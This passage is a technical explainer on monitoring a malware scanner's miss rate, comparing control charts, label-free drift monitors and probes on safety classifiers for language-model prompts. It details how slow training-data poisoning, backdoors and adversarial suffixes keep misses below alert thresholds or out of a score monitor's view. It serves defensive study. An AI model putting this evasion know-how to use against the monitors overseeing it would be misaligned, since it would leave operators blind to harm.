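All these calculations assume that one result doesn't help predict the next. Bursts of near-identical files violate that assumption and cause false alarms in a CUSUM as well as in a weekly alert. If the scanner misses ten identical files in a row, a CUSUM that starts at zero rises to 10 × 0.693 = 6.93, which is above the limit of 6.5.

If all malicious files came in groups of ten, as in the earlier example, the scanner would miss about five groups a week even with the FNR unchanged at 5%, and each missed group would set off the CUSUM. A chart designed to give one false alarm a year would give about five a week. The operator can prevent this by counting each group of near-copies as one case, although this leaves fewer cases to chart.

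Related cases are harder to handle when they don't form obvious groups. Prati and de Faria studied this with records from an electricity market and from US airlines. They trained a classifier on the early records, left it unchanged, and set the monitors' limits using shuffled data. Shuffling removes any relation between successive cases. When they restored the original order without adding any fault, the monitors raised an alarm in 68% to 99% of runs.

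Prati and de Faria estimated how much the correlation between successive cases increased random variation, then adjusted for it. On the electricity data, this reduced the share of runs in which their main monitor raised an alarm from 99% to between 22% and 25%. They attribute the remaining alarms to real drift.

The adjustment also made the monitor much less sensitive. When Prati and de Faria deliberately damaged the classifier's inputs in the electricity data, the adjustment reduced detection from at least 91% of runs to between 9% and 29%. Setting the limits on data in their original order removed the false alarms but left the monitors almost unable to detect the damage. An operator should test a monitor on past cases in their original order, with and without an artificial fault, before relying on its calculated false alarm rate.

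## Can an alert come before the labels do?

Every method so far counts known misses, so it has to wait for labels, which can take months in card fraud. The scanner's inputs and scores are available at once, so by the end of the week the operator knows the type and score of all one million files, though investigators may still be finding misses a month later. A monitor that uses this information can raise an alarm early, but the alarm shows only that the files or the scores have changed. The FNR may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

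### How monitors work without labels

The population stability index (PSI) sorts cases into bins and compares the share in each bin with a reference period. If qᵢ is the reference share of bin i and pᵢ is the current share:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is the sum of the two KL divergences between the distributions, one in each direction. Suppose the mix of files reaching the scanner changes:

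| File type | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 60% | 40% | 0.081 |
| Documents | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| Archives | 10% | 25% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.226 |

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives a rule of thumb that treats anything above 0.2 as a significant change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), which concerns credit scoring, gives a version of the rule with a threshold of 0.25. The scanner's files would show a significant change under the first rule but not under the second.

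The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. If F(x) is the share of cases with a score of x or less, the test finds the score at which the recent and reference shares differ most:

D = maximum over x of |F recent(x) − F reference(x)|

If 97% of files scored below 0.1 in the reference period and 94% do now, D is at least 0.03. For a single test at the 5% level, the cut-off for D is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the two sample sizes. The cut-off is 0.061 with 1,000 files in each sample and 0.0019 with a million.

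Other methods try to estimate the classifier's errors from its confidence. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that of all the files given a 30% probability of being malicious, 30% really are. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out the formulas, from which an estimate of the FNR follows:

Expected TP = sum of the probabilities of all flagged files

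Expected FN = sum of the probabilities of all passed files

Estimated FNR = expected FN / (expected TP + expected FN)

If the scanner's 1,950 flagged files have an average probability of 0.487, about 950 of them should be malicious. If the 998,050 passed files average 0.00005, about 50 of them should be malicious too, and the estimated FNR is 5%. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the second average. An error that raised it to 0.0001 would raise the estimate to about 100 misses and an FNR of 9.5%.

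Such errors are likely when positives are rare. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that confidence-based methods make larger errors on rarer classes when they calibrate all classes in the same way. Its remedy is to calibrate each class separately.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). The analyst first uses labelled data to find a confidence level t such that the share of cases below t equals the classifier's error rate. The share of new, unlabelled cases below t then estimates the current error rate. In tests on image and text classifiers, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But ATC estimates total error, which barely changes when the scanner's FNR doubles.

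### Shifts without misses, and misses without a shift

The jump in archives might be harmless. A large customer that starts scanning its backups can add 150,000 clean archives in a week while the malicious files stay the same. The PSI is then 0.226, but the FNR is still 5%.

A shift in the scores is no easier to interpret. In the earlier audit example, 20,000 passed files had scores near the decision threshold, and 40 of them were malicious. Suppose the number of files near the threshold doubles to 40,000. If the added files resemble the old ones, they contain another 40 misses and the FNR rises to 8.7%. If they all come from an update to a popular accounting program, they contain no misses and the FNR stays at 5%. CBPE estimates 8.7% in both cases because the scores are identical.

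Garg and colleagues prove that, without labels, an analyst can work out a classifier's accuracy only by assuming enough about how the data changed to determine the relation between inputs and correct labels. One common assumption is that files with the same features are as likely to be malicious as before. Another is that malicious files look the same as before but have become more or less common. In a simple example with two overlapping groups, the two assumptions give different error rates for the same unlabelled data.

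More dangerously, the scanner could miss every malicious file without setting off the KS test. Malicious files make up 0.1% of its traffic, so even if all of them moved from the highest score to the lowest, D would change by at most 0.001, which is below the cut-off of 0.0019 for two samples of a million files each.

A count of flagged files would reveal that extreme case, because the count would fall from 1,950 to 1,000. If the FNR merely doubled, the count would fall by only 50, to 1,900, which is roughly the size of drop that ordinary weekly variation produces. If the additional misses came from a new malware family, on top of the usual 1,000 malicious files, the count wouldn't change.

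CBPE has the same limitation. Suppose 50 files from a new family arrive and the scanner gives each a probability of 0.00001. The true number of misses doubles, but CBPE's expected number rises by 0.0005.

Lafrance and colleagues observed a silent decline of this kind in their simulation of survey data. None of their label-free monitors gave a reliable signal, and one that checked whether the answers still fitted their old pattern never raised an alarm.

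### False alarms when nothing has changed

The PSI's fixed cut-offs don't change with sample size. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* describes work showing that the proper cut-off falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of bins. With ten bins and a much larger reference sample, a test at the 5% level has a cut-off of about 16.9 / n for a batch of n cases, which gives 0.34 for 50 cases, 0.08 for 200 and 0.017 for 1,000. A fixed limit of 0.2 is therefore too strict for small batches and too lax for large ones.

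This helps explain why the PSI gave so many false alarms on small batches in Singh's 30-day simulations. He drew daily batches from about 30,000 census records with 14 features and repeated each simulation five times. The average number of false-alarm days fell to 1.6 with batches of 200 cases and 0.4 with batches of 250, so he recommends the PSI only for batches of more than about 200.

Sampling error doesn't explain all of the false alarms, though. For batches of 100, the formula above implies false alarms on about 22% of days, even when an alarm on any of the 14 features counts, but Singh recorded them on 29 days out of 30. Some categories in the census data may be so rare that their bins were nearly empty, which can make the logarithm in the formula very large.

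Singh then gradually raised the ages in the data over ten days and counted the share of days with an alarm. These are the results for batches of 200:

| Monitor | False-alarm days in 30 | Alarm days, ages raised by 5 years | Alarm days, ages raised by 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS test | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| Classifier trained to tell old data from new | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
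| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last monitor had no false alarms because it rarely raised an alarm, with or without drift. The KS test did best overall. Singh did not measure whether any model made more errors on the older population, so these rates measure only how often the monitors detected a change in age.

Singh's tables show the same false-alarm counts with and without a Bonferroni correction, possibly because his software applied a correction in both runs. An uncorrected KS test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false-alarm days in 30 for a single continuous feature, and more for 14, but Singh's "standard" test gave 0.4 at most. The corrected level he reports, 0.007, is also wrong for 14 features, since 0.05 / 14 is 0.0036.

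Real traffic is less uniform than random batches from one dataset. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a KS monitor on the scores of a classifier that detects harmful prompts to language models. Replacing the uniform set of harmless prompts with a mixture that included chat, code and creative writing raised the false alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

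### What sets off an alarm on a safety classifier

Leong's main experiment covered four such classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 runs. Each run fed a classifier 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The shifted prompts included paraphrased harmful requests, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and harmful requests with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text chosen by an automated search to lower a classifier's score.

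The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. Leong ran it on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest value of D in each, and set the alarm limit at the 97th percentile of those values.

All 800 runs eventually raised an alarm, but 68 did so before the shift began. The other 732 (91.5%) had a correctly timed first alarm. Each run also had a paired control stream of harmless prompts, and 45 of these controls (5.6%) raised an alarm. Seven runs failed both checks, so 694 runs (86.8%) had a correctly timed alarm and a quiet control. With the shorter window, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the shift.

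| Classifier | Prompts until alarm, paraphrases | Prompts until alarm, adversarial suffixes | Controls with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 37 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 25 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 28 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 28 | 8.0% |

No classifier was fastest for both kinds of shift, so a monitor tuned on one classifier may be slow on another.

Leong describes the 86.8% as detection of a constructed change in scores, not of lost accuracy, so it is not a detection rate for misses. The prompts before the shift were harmless and most of those after it were harmful, so even a classifier that recognised every harmful prompt would have produced a large change in scores and a quick alarm. One kind of shift was meant to hide harmful requests inside long documents, but the software kept only the first 1,000 characters, which cut the harmful passage entirely from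 200 of the 300 examples. The monitor still raised alarms, mostly in response to the remaining harmless text.

A smaller experiment came closer to testing for misses. Leong took 22 harmful prompts whose adversarial suffixes had made DeBERTa classify them as safe. DeBERTa's monitor raised an alarm in only 2 of 40 runs, because most of these prompts scored about 0.01, like ordinary harmless ones. The monitor on Llama Guard 3, which the suffixes did not target, raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs on the same prompts. The exact rates are unreliable because all the runs reused the same 22 examples, four of which lost their suffix to the 1,000-character limit. But the same problem affects any score monitor, because a harmful case that the classifier confidently passes has a normal-looking score.

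Comparing two classifiers' scores case by case worked better. Leong counted a difference as unusual if it was larger than 95% of those on clean prompts. In a separate set of 49 adversarial prompts that DeBERTa let through, its score differed unusually from Llama Guard 3's on 37 and from Text-Moderation's on 46. With that limit, a second scanner would flag about 50,000 harmless files a week, so the operator would need a much stricter limit or an easy way to check them.

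Shifts are also harder to detect when the shifted prompts are rare. In simulations that mixed shifted prompts with ordinary ones, the KS monitor with a window of 100 detected the change at least 80% of the time only when shifted prompts made up 20% of traffic. A CUSUM on the scores reached that rate when they made up 4%, after about 930 prompts. However, on the mixed harmless traffic described above, the CUSUM gave false alarms in nearly every stream in one run and in 6.6% of streams in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

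### Detecting new kinds of harmful input

Even if a miss has an ordinary score, the classifier's internal calculations may contain signs of it. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) use these signs to monitor classifiers that check language model output. They train two probes, which are small logistic regressions, to estimate the probability that a classifier's verdict is wrong from its internal state. One probe covers the items the classifier passes and the other covers those it blocks. Both need labelled examples for training but not for monitoring.

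The alarm is a form of CUSUM. It counts items whose verdicts the probe flags as doubtful and fires when the count stays above its normal rate for long enough. It keeps separate counts for passed and blocked items, so it also indicates whether the likely problem is misses or false positives.

Sandoval and Topcu tested the monitor on Llama-Guard-3 with what they call attack campaigns, where an "attack" is a kind of harmful content, such as fraud or disinformation, that they had left out of the probes' training data. Nobody tampered with training data, and the method doesn't assume an adversary. The experiment therefore tests how the monitor reacts to unfamiliar harm and provides no direct evidence about poisoning.

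Each test began with 2,000 items of normal traffic, and the share of attack items then rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 tests, which covered ten kinds of harm with ten random seeds each. The median attack share at the first alarm was 11.5%. By then, about 7,300 items had arrived since the rise began, roughly 420 of them attacks. Every first alarm came from the count of passed items, which was the correct source because the attacks mainly produced misses.

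On 90 streams without drift, the monitor gave 14 false alarms (15.6%). It had been set to allow a generous rate of up to 30% per stream. The 90 streams were variations on a single composed stream, so they are weaker evidence than 90 independent samples of traffic would be.

A simpler monitor did nearly as well:

| Monitor | Attack streams detected | Median attack share at first alarm | Drift-free streams with an alarm |
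|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on the internal state | 100 of 100 | 0.115 | 14 of 90 |
| KS test on scores | 100 of 100 | 0.134 | 0 of 90 |
| ATC | Not reported | Not reported | 90 of 90 |

The KS test needed about 1,200 more items than the probes but gave no false alarms, so it may be the better choice if the only goal is to raise an alarm. ATC failed because the share of low-confidence items rose from 6.1% in the calibration data to 7.3% in later traffic, even though nothing had been injected, and that small difference set off the alarm every time.

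The internal state had a clearer advantage in identifying individual misses. On the same dataset, probes that read it caught 35% of the unsafe items that Llama-Guard-3 had passed, compared with 10% for probes that read only the confidence score. Sandoval and Topcu attribute the gap to unsafe items that the classifier confidently labeled "safe". Operators who use a classifier through another company's interface usually can't read its internal state, so they are limited to the confidence score.

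### Using an alarm to decide when to buy labels

Sandoval and Topcu bought labels after each alarm in another 100 simulated campaigns. They used an audit of 300 items to update the probes and another 300 items to check the result. If the update failed the check, they could enlarge the audit up to three times. Campaigns used a median of 600 labels, a mean of 870 and a maximum of 1,500. An update passed the check in 79 campaigns, 64 of them after the first audit. The other 21 would have required retraining the classifier itself.

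These audits were large enough to guide a repair but too small to test for a ten percent relative rise in the FNR. In one campaign, the classifier and its probes together had an FNR of 19% before the drift, so a rise of that size would be 1.9 percentage points. A 300-item checking set contained 47 unsafe items, so one more miss raised the measured FNR by 2.1 points. Even among the 79 accepted updates, measured recall improved in only 44.

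The scanner would need many more reviews, because 600 files chosen at random would contain fewer than one malicious file on average. The operator has to look where the change occurred. In the PSI example, archives contributed 0.137 of the total 0.226, so reviews would naturally start there. Suppose the increase includes 5,000 files in a format the scanner has rarely seen, and the scanner passed them all. If reviewers check 300 at random and three are malicious, the format accounts for about 50 misses, as many as the scanner normally has in a week. If they find none, there could still be as many as 48 at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out five or more at the same level would take about 2,250 reviews.

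Several recent proposals also separate the alarm from the decision it leads to. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes a system that sends an alert instead of retraining when drift appears but labels are scarce, or when labels don't show a large enough decline in performance. It then monitors more closely for a while and retrains only if enough labels arrive while the drift signal persists. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), a controller uses several drift measures on unlabelled data to choose among responses within a budget. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) requests labels when its estimate of a model's performance becomes too uncertain, starting with the cases that add most to the uncertainty. Choosing cases this way saves labels, but like any audit guided by scores, it needs some random sampling to find positives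 that the model confidently classifies as negative.

More false alarms are acceptable when an alarm only triggers labelling than when it takes a classifier out of service. If each of the 14 false alarms in the drift-free streams had triggered 600 labels, the average would have been about 93 labels per stream of 19,000 items.

Labels collected after an alarm should not be added directly to the weekly FNR. Suppose a special search of the new archives finds ten misses that the routine process would have overlooked. Adding them to an ordinary week gives 60 misses among 1,010 positives, or 5.9%, which triggers the 5.5% alert even though the scanner is no worse. The operator can exclude these cases from the weekly figure or weight them according to their chance of selection, as in any other audit that samples cases unevenly.

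Routine labelling also has to continue when the label-free monitor raises no alarm. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences in which one campaign followed another, adding each repaired campaign to the monitor's baseline of normal traffic. In two of the sequences, a later campaign set off no alarm. No audit was done without an alarm, so nobody could establish whether either campaign had done harm.

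## How can slow poisoning stay under the threshold?

Most of the FNR rises described so far were not caused by an attacker. An attacker who can influence the training data may be able to control how fast the FNR rises and keep each rise too small to set off the alert.

### The retraining loop

Malware changes, so suppose the scanner's company retrains it every month on recent files. The company labels a file malicious if the scanner flagged it and analysts confirmed the result, and harmless if the scanner passed it and nobody complained. A missed malicious file therefore enters the training set labeled harmless, which makes the next model more likely to pass similar files. After each retraining, the company measures the new model's FNR and uses it as the next baseline.

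An attacker can exploit this loop by getting misleading files into the training data. If the next model misses more malware, more malicious files enter the following training set labeled as harmless. The alert level rises too, because the company calculates it from the new model's FNR.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied a similar loop in a detector of network attacks. Each week, the detector was retrained from scratch on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything the old detector had flagged, so any poisoned traffic it missed stayed in the training data.

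### Small rises that compound

Suppose that poisoning raises the scanner's FNR by 9% of its current value at each retraining. The alert compares each model with the one before it and fires above a ten percent rise, so the true rate never reaches the alert level. Yet after eight retrainings, the FNR has almost doubled:

5% × 1.09⁸ = 9.96%

| Retraining | Baseline | Alert level | New FNR | Total rise since the start |
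|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 5.50% | 5.45% | 9% |
| 2 | 5.45% | 6.00% | 5.94% | 19% |
| 4 | 6.48% | 7.12% | 7.06% | 41% |
| 6 | 7.69% | 8.46% | 8.39% | 68% |
| 8 | 9.14% | 10.05% | 9.96% | 99% |

With monthly retraining, this takes eight months, and by the end the scanner misses about 50 more malicious files a week. Running the old and new models on the same test files won't expose the gradual increase if the company compares each model only with its predecessor, because every comparison shows a rise of only 9%. If the company compared each model with a frozen baseline instead, it would see the FNR pass 5.5% at the second retraining.

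The table gives true rates, and weekly measurements are much noisier. Suppose the operator knows each previous model's true rate and checks one week of 1,000 positives after each retraining. The alert fires after 3.7 of the eight retrainings on average, and the chance that it never fires is below 1%. But if the scanner had not changed, the alert would still fire after 1.7 of the eight retrainings on average, and at least once in 85% of eight-retraining periods. An operator who is used to false alarms might dismiss the real ones.

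A more patient attacker could raise the FNR by 3% at each retraining. Doubling it would take 24 retrainings, and the first would increase the chance of an alert only from 21% to 28%.

### A lasting rise just below the limit

A frozen baseline prevents this compounding but still allows a permanent rise. If poisoning takes the FNR to 5.45% and holds it there, about 4.5 extra malicious files get through each week, or 234 a year. A doubling of the FNR would do much more harm, letting through about 2,600 extra files a year.

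A higher alert limit lets an attacker raise the FNR further before an alert becomes likely. An operator tired of false alarms may replace the 5.5% level with the p-chart limit of 7.07%. If poisoning then raises the true FNR to 6%, the chart signals in about one week in twelve. On average, about 120 additional malicious files get through before the first signal.

A rise to 5.45% is hard to see in any one week, but the evidence accumulates. A CUSUM set up to detect a rise to 5.5% would take about eight weeks on average to signal at 5.45%, only slightly longer than for the full ten percent rise.

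### One family hidden in the total

An attacker may not care about the overall miss rate. A criminal group that sells one kind of malware mainly wants the scanner to miss that kind.

Suppose this family makes up 0.5% of malicious files, or five a week, and poisoning makes the scanner miss all of them. It still misses 5% of the other 995:

FNR = (5 + 0.05 × 995) / 1,000 = 5.475%

The total has risen by 9.5%, which is below the alert level, although the scanner now catches none of this family's files, down from 95%. The change would be obvious on a separate chart for the family, because a scanner with a 5% miss rate would miss all five files in a week only about once in 3.2 million weeks.

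If p is the baseline FNR, the largest share of positives that the scanner can miss completely without exceeding a ten percent rise is 0.1p / (1 − p):

| Baseline FNR | Largest share missed completely | Files per 1,000 positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 1 |
| 5% | 0.53% | 5 |
| 20% | 2.5% | 25 |

A less accurate classifier can therefore hide a larger family.

This can also happen repeatedly if the baseline moves. Suppose the scanner stops detecting one more family of this size at each of eight retrainings. The FNR rises by 0.475 percentage points each time and ends at 8.8%. The first rise is 9.5% of the previous rate and the last is 5.7%, so each rise is harder to detect as the damage grows.

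### Labels that hide the misses

The calculations above assume that the operator labels every positive correctly. If an attacker can also corrupt the labels used for monitoring, the measured FNR may stay normal while the true rate rises.

Suppose that the scanner's misses double from 50 to 100, but 48 of the missed files end up in the records as harmless, perhaps because of false reports that they are safe. Those files disappear from both the misses and the positives:

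Measured FNR = (100 − 48) / (1,000 − 48) = 5.46%

In a week when the scanner passes almost a million files, 48 wrong labels are enough to keep a doubling of the miss rate from triggering an alert set at 5.5%.

The retraining loop can produce the same error without any false reports. If the company takes its test files from the same records as its training files, a harmful file that the classifier missed and nobody noticed is labeled harmless in both. A new model that also misses it is scored as correct.

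*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) found a similar problem in image classifiers that learn new categories in stages. An attack that corrupted the images for one stage also affected the validation images that developers use to check progress. Accuracy looked reasonable on those images but was much worse on clean test images. The experiment measured accuracy rather than misses, but an FNR calculated from poisoned test data has the same weakness.

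### The boiling frog experiments

Rubinstein and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on slow poisoning, named after the folktale of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. They attacked a detector that learns the usual patterns of traffic across a network and flags large departures from them. An attacker who plans to flood a victim with traffic first adds extra traffic along the same route, so that the retrained detector treats large swings there as normal.

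They first tested poisoning within a single week, using records from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 access points. To measure the FNR, they inserted artificial attacks on each of 144 routes in each of 2,016 five-minute intervals. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of them. After a week of poisoning that increased average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) had reported a similar rise, from 4% to 24%, for the same increase in traffic.

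In the slow version, the attacker increased traffic a little more each week:

| Growth in traffic on the affected links | FNR after three weeks |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67% |
| 5% a week | 50% |
| 15% a week | Over 70% |

Reaching an FNR of 50% in a single week would have taken an increase of about 18%. Against slow poisoning that grew by 1%, 2% or 5% a week, the detector's filter removed only about 5% of the added traffic before each retraining. At 15% a week, the filter removed much more at first, but after a month the poisoned detector was rejecting no more than at the slower rates.

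Rubinstein and colleagues ran these longer tests on simulated traffic whose overall pattern stayed the same from week to week. Traffic in the six months of real records changed so much that the detector worked inconsistently even without an attack. The simulation is good evidence that slow poisoning can defeat this detector under stable conditions, but it doesn't show how the attack would interact with natural drift.

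The experiment is also weaker evidence about FNR alerts than its name suggests. The added traffic grew slowly enough to stay below a threshold, but the FNR rose from 3.67% to 50% in three weeks. That means it more than doubled each week on average, which is far above a ten percent limit. An FNR alert might still not have fired, because the attacker launched the flood only after the poisoning was complete, so until then there were no real attacks to miss. An operator who regularly inserted test attacks would have had a good chance of noticing the change.

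Later work on a different kind of detector was more reassuring. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested poisoning against neural networks that detect attacks on industrial equipment. The operator retrained these detectors on new sensor readings, excluding any that had triggered an alert. The attacker knew everything about the detector, including the retraining schedule, but could only falsify sensor readings. On synthetic data, poisoning worked for a limited set of attacks. On SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water-treatment test plant, it failed for all ten relevant attacks.

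That result covers one type of neural network and ten attacks, so it doesn't establish that industrial detectors in general are safe. Later in 2020, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* studied the same kind of detector. The NIST report on adversarial machine learning treats poisoning during retraining as a real danger for these detectors.

### Gradual drift in simulated robots

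Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, added a steadily growing error to the sensor readings of four simulated walking robots. A model predicted each robot's next readings, and several detectors checked for unusually large prediction errors. The share of runs in which a detector raised an alarm jumped from about 0% to 100% within a narrow range of growth rates. Below that range, the detectors classified the drift as normal variation.

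The alarm could also come too late for one fragile robot. At one setting, the robot fell before any detector fired, an average of 25 steps after the drift began.

These experiments used no classifier and no poisoned training data, so they are evidence only about gradual drift. Each run also ended 700 steps after the drift began, while the error was still growing, so some undetected drifts might have set off an alarm in a longer run.

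Hong also reports that no detector flagged an error that swung back and forth. But at the same setting, the steady error grew to as much as 700 times the largest swing, so the two results are hard to compare.

### Damage that appears all at once

Poisoning can also prepare a model for a sudden failure while its measured performance stays almost normal. Pang, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) on an image classifier that updated itself with each new batch of 100 images. They trained it normally for 20,000 updates and then fed it poisoned batches for 1,000 more. They designed the poison to keep accuracy steady while making the model unusually sensitive to one later batch.

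| Stage | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| After normal training | 83.38% | 16.62% |
| After 1,000 poisoned updates | 82.09% | 17.91% |
| After one more update | 27.66% | 72.34% |

During the poisoned phase, the error rate rose by about 8% of its starting value, so even an alert set for a 10% relative rise in total error would probably not have fired. The batch that caused the collapse was clean. For comparison, a single poisoned batch without this preparation reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

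An alert would fire after the collapse, but by then the damaged model would already be in use. This delay matters most for systems that update themselves continuously, because a company that retrains its scanner once a month has time to test each version before release.

The attacker also needs the model's current parameters at every update and the final batch in advance. If every image in the preparatory phase is poisoned, those images make up only 4.8% of all the data the model has ever received, but the attacker has to control the whole stream for 1,000 updates in a row. Pang and colleagues point out that some of this access is realistic in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and each receives a copy of its parameters.

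### Why a backdoor is different

A backdoor is a hidden rule that poisoning adds to a model. The scanner still catches ordinary malware but passes any malicious file that contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual combination of features. The slow poisoning described above raises the miss rate on malware that is already arriving. But a backdoor may leave the measured FNR at 5%, because none of the week's positives contains the trigger until the attacker uses it.

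Once the attacker starts using the backdoor, the alert depends on whether analysts find the files with the trigger that get through. If n of these files get through and analysts later identify all of them, the measured FNR is (50 + n) / (1,000 + n). Five files give 5.47% and six give 5.57%, so the sixth sets off the alert. If nobody identifies them, the measured FNR stays at 5% however many get through.

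*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested backdoors against malware classifiers paired with drift detectors. The drift detector flags files that look unlike the training data, and in most tests an analyst inspected the 500 most unusual files from a month of traffic. To succeed, a malicious file had to pass the classifier and avoid inspection.

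The attacker knew 10% of the original training data and could not change any labels. The poison was harmless, correctly labelled files with the trigger added. Yang and colleagues assumed that these files could reach the training set through public platforms where anyone can upload samples and security companies collect them.

They also added the same trigger to malware without poisoning the classifier first, which makes it possible to see how much the poisoning contributed. These are the shares of altered malware that got past the classifier alone, for triggers designed on a copy of the same type of model:

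| Dataset and size of trigger | Without poisoning | With poisoning | Poisoned files added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows files, small | 77.7% | 85.5% | 1,000 |
| Windows files, large | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |
| Android apps, small | 72.1% | 87.8% | 4,000 |
| Android apps, large | 98.9% | 99.98% | 4,000 |

With a large trigger, disguising the malware was enough to fool the classifier, and poisoning added almost nothing. Poisoning helped more with small triggers, raising the attack's success rate by 8 percentage points on the Windows files and 16 on the Android apps. With some other trigger designs, it made the attack slightly less successful. A headline such as "100 poisoned files fool the classifier 100% of the time" would therefore exaggerate the effect of poisoning, even though it is accurate for one large trigger.

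Against drift detectors built on an autoencoder (a network that compresses each file's features and then reconstructs them), adding more poison could reduce the attack's overall success rate. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder has to keep the poisoned files distinct to reconstruct them, and there isn't enough room for them all near the centre of the harmless group. It therefore moves files with the trigger further away, where they look more unusual. In one small detector, the average anomaly score of the attacker's malware roughly doubled, from 504 to 1,016, as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. In a larger detector tested with the same trigger, the score fell slightly, so an operator can't rely on this effect.

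The study covers a single retraining in which all the newly added files came from the attacker. It doesn't test whether an attacker could stay hidden over many retrainings.

### Would an attacker know enough?

Slow poisoning is still possible, although there is some merit to the objections that attackers rarely know the alert threshold and rarely control enough of the training data.

An attacker doesn't need to know the exact threshold to stay below it. Ten percent is an obvious guess, and a cautious attacker can aim for a much smaller rise. A group that wants to protect one small malware family may stay below the threshold without trying, because the family is too small to change the total FNR much. But the attack can be exposed if the family spreads. If it grows to 2% of all malicious files and the scanner still misses every one, the total FNR reaches 6.9%, provided that analysts eventually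 find and label the files.

The size of the rise is harder to control. The example of eight 9% steps assumes that the attacker can predict how each retraining will change the FNR. In the boiling frog experiments, a modest weekly increase in traffic caused a very large increase in misses, and in the malware study more poison sometimes weakened the attack. An attacker can test whether the scanner passes a particular file, but can't easily measure its miss rate on everybody else's malware. A steady climb just below the limit is therefore better treated as a worst case than as a likely attack.

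An attacker with only partial knowledge of the network can still do harm. In a comparison by Rubinstein and colleagues, a 10% increase in traffic let an attacker who could see only the traffic entering at one point raise the FNR to 28%, while one who knew all current and future traffic raised it to 38%. An attacker who added traffic at random was less effective than either. But full knowledge did not help against the industrial detectors in Kravchik and Shabtai's tests, so the detector's design can matter more than what the attacker knows.

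The amount of poisoned data needed also varies with the goal. In a case study in Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, a training set with 1% poisoned emails made a spam filter block 40% of legitimate mail. That attack raised false positives, so an alert on the FNR would not have detected it.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a forum post, reports that the success of one attack on language models depended on the share of poisoned examples in the training data. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000. Earlier research had found that the absolute number mattered. A commenter on the post suggests that the type of attack explains the difference. Clean data would counteract a broad change in behaviour but not a backdoor with a rare trigger, because no clean example contains the trigger.

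If the same is true of malware classifiers, an attacker who wanted to raise the FNR in general would have to poison a constant share of the training data, which would take more poisoned files as the company collected more clean ones. A backdoor might need only a fixed number of poisoned files.

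## What catches slow poisoning?

Suppose poisoning raises the scanner's FNR by 2% of its current value every week, starting from 5%. The first increase adds one miss to the weekly count, and the eighteenth adds only 1.4. Chance alone typically moves the count by about ten misses from one week to the next (√2 × 6.9 = 9.7), so a rule that compares each week with the one before can't separate these increases from noise. An alert that fires whenever misses rise by more than 10% in a week would go off in about 31% of weeks if the FNR were constant, and in about 35% of weeks at the start of the rise.

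### Adding up the excess

A frozen baseline lets the operator compare all the misses so far with the number expected at 5%. After n weeks of the slow rise, the expected excess is:

Total excess = 50 × (1.02 + 1.02² + … + 1.02ⁿ − n)

The standard deviation of the total is 6.9 × √n, so it grows more slowly than the excess:

| Week | FNR | Expected misses that week | Total excess so far | Three standard deviations of the total |
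|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 51 | 1 | 21 |
| 5 | 5.5% | 55 | 15 | 46 |
| 11 | 6.2% | 62 | 71 | 69 |
| 18 | 7.1% | 71 | 192 | 88 |

The total excess passes three standard deviations after 11 weeks, when the FNR is about 6.2%. The expected weekly FNR doesn't reach the p-chart's single-week limit of 7.07% until week 18. Over those seven weeks, the poisoned classifier misses about 120 more malicious files than it would at the baseline rate. These are averages, and either signal can come earlier or later by chance.

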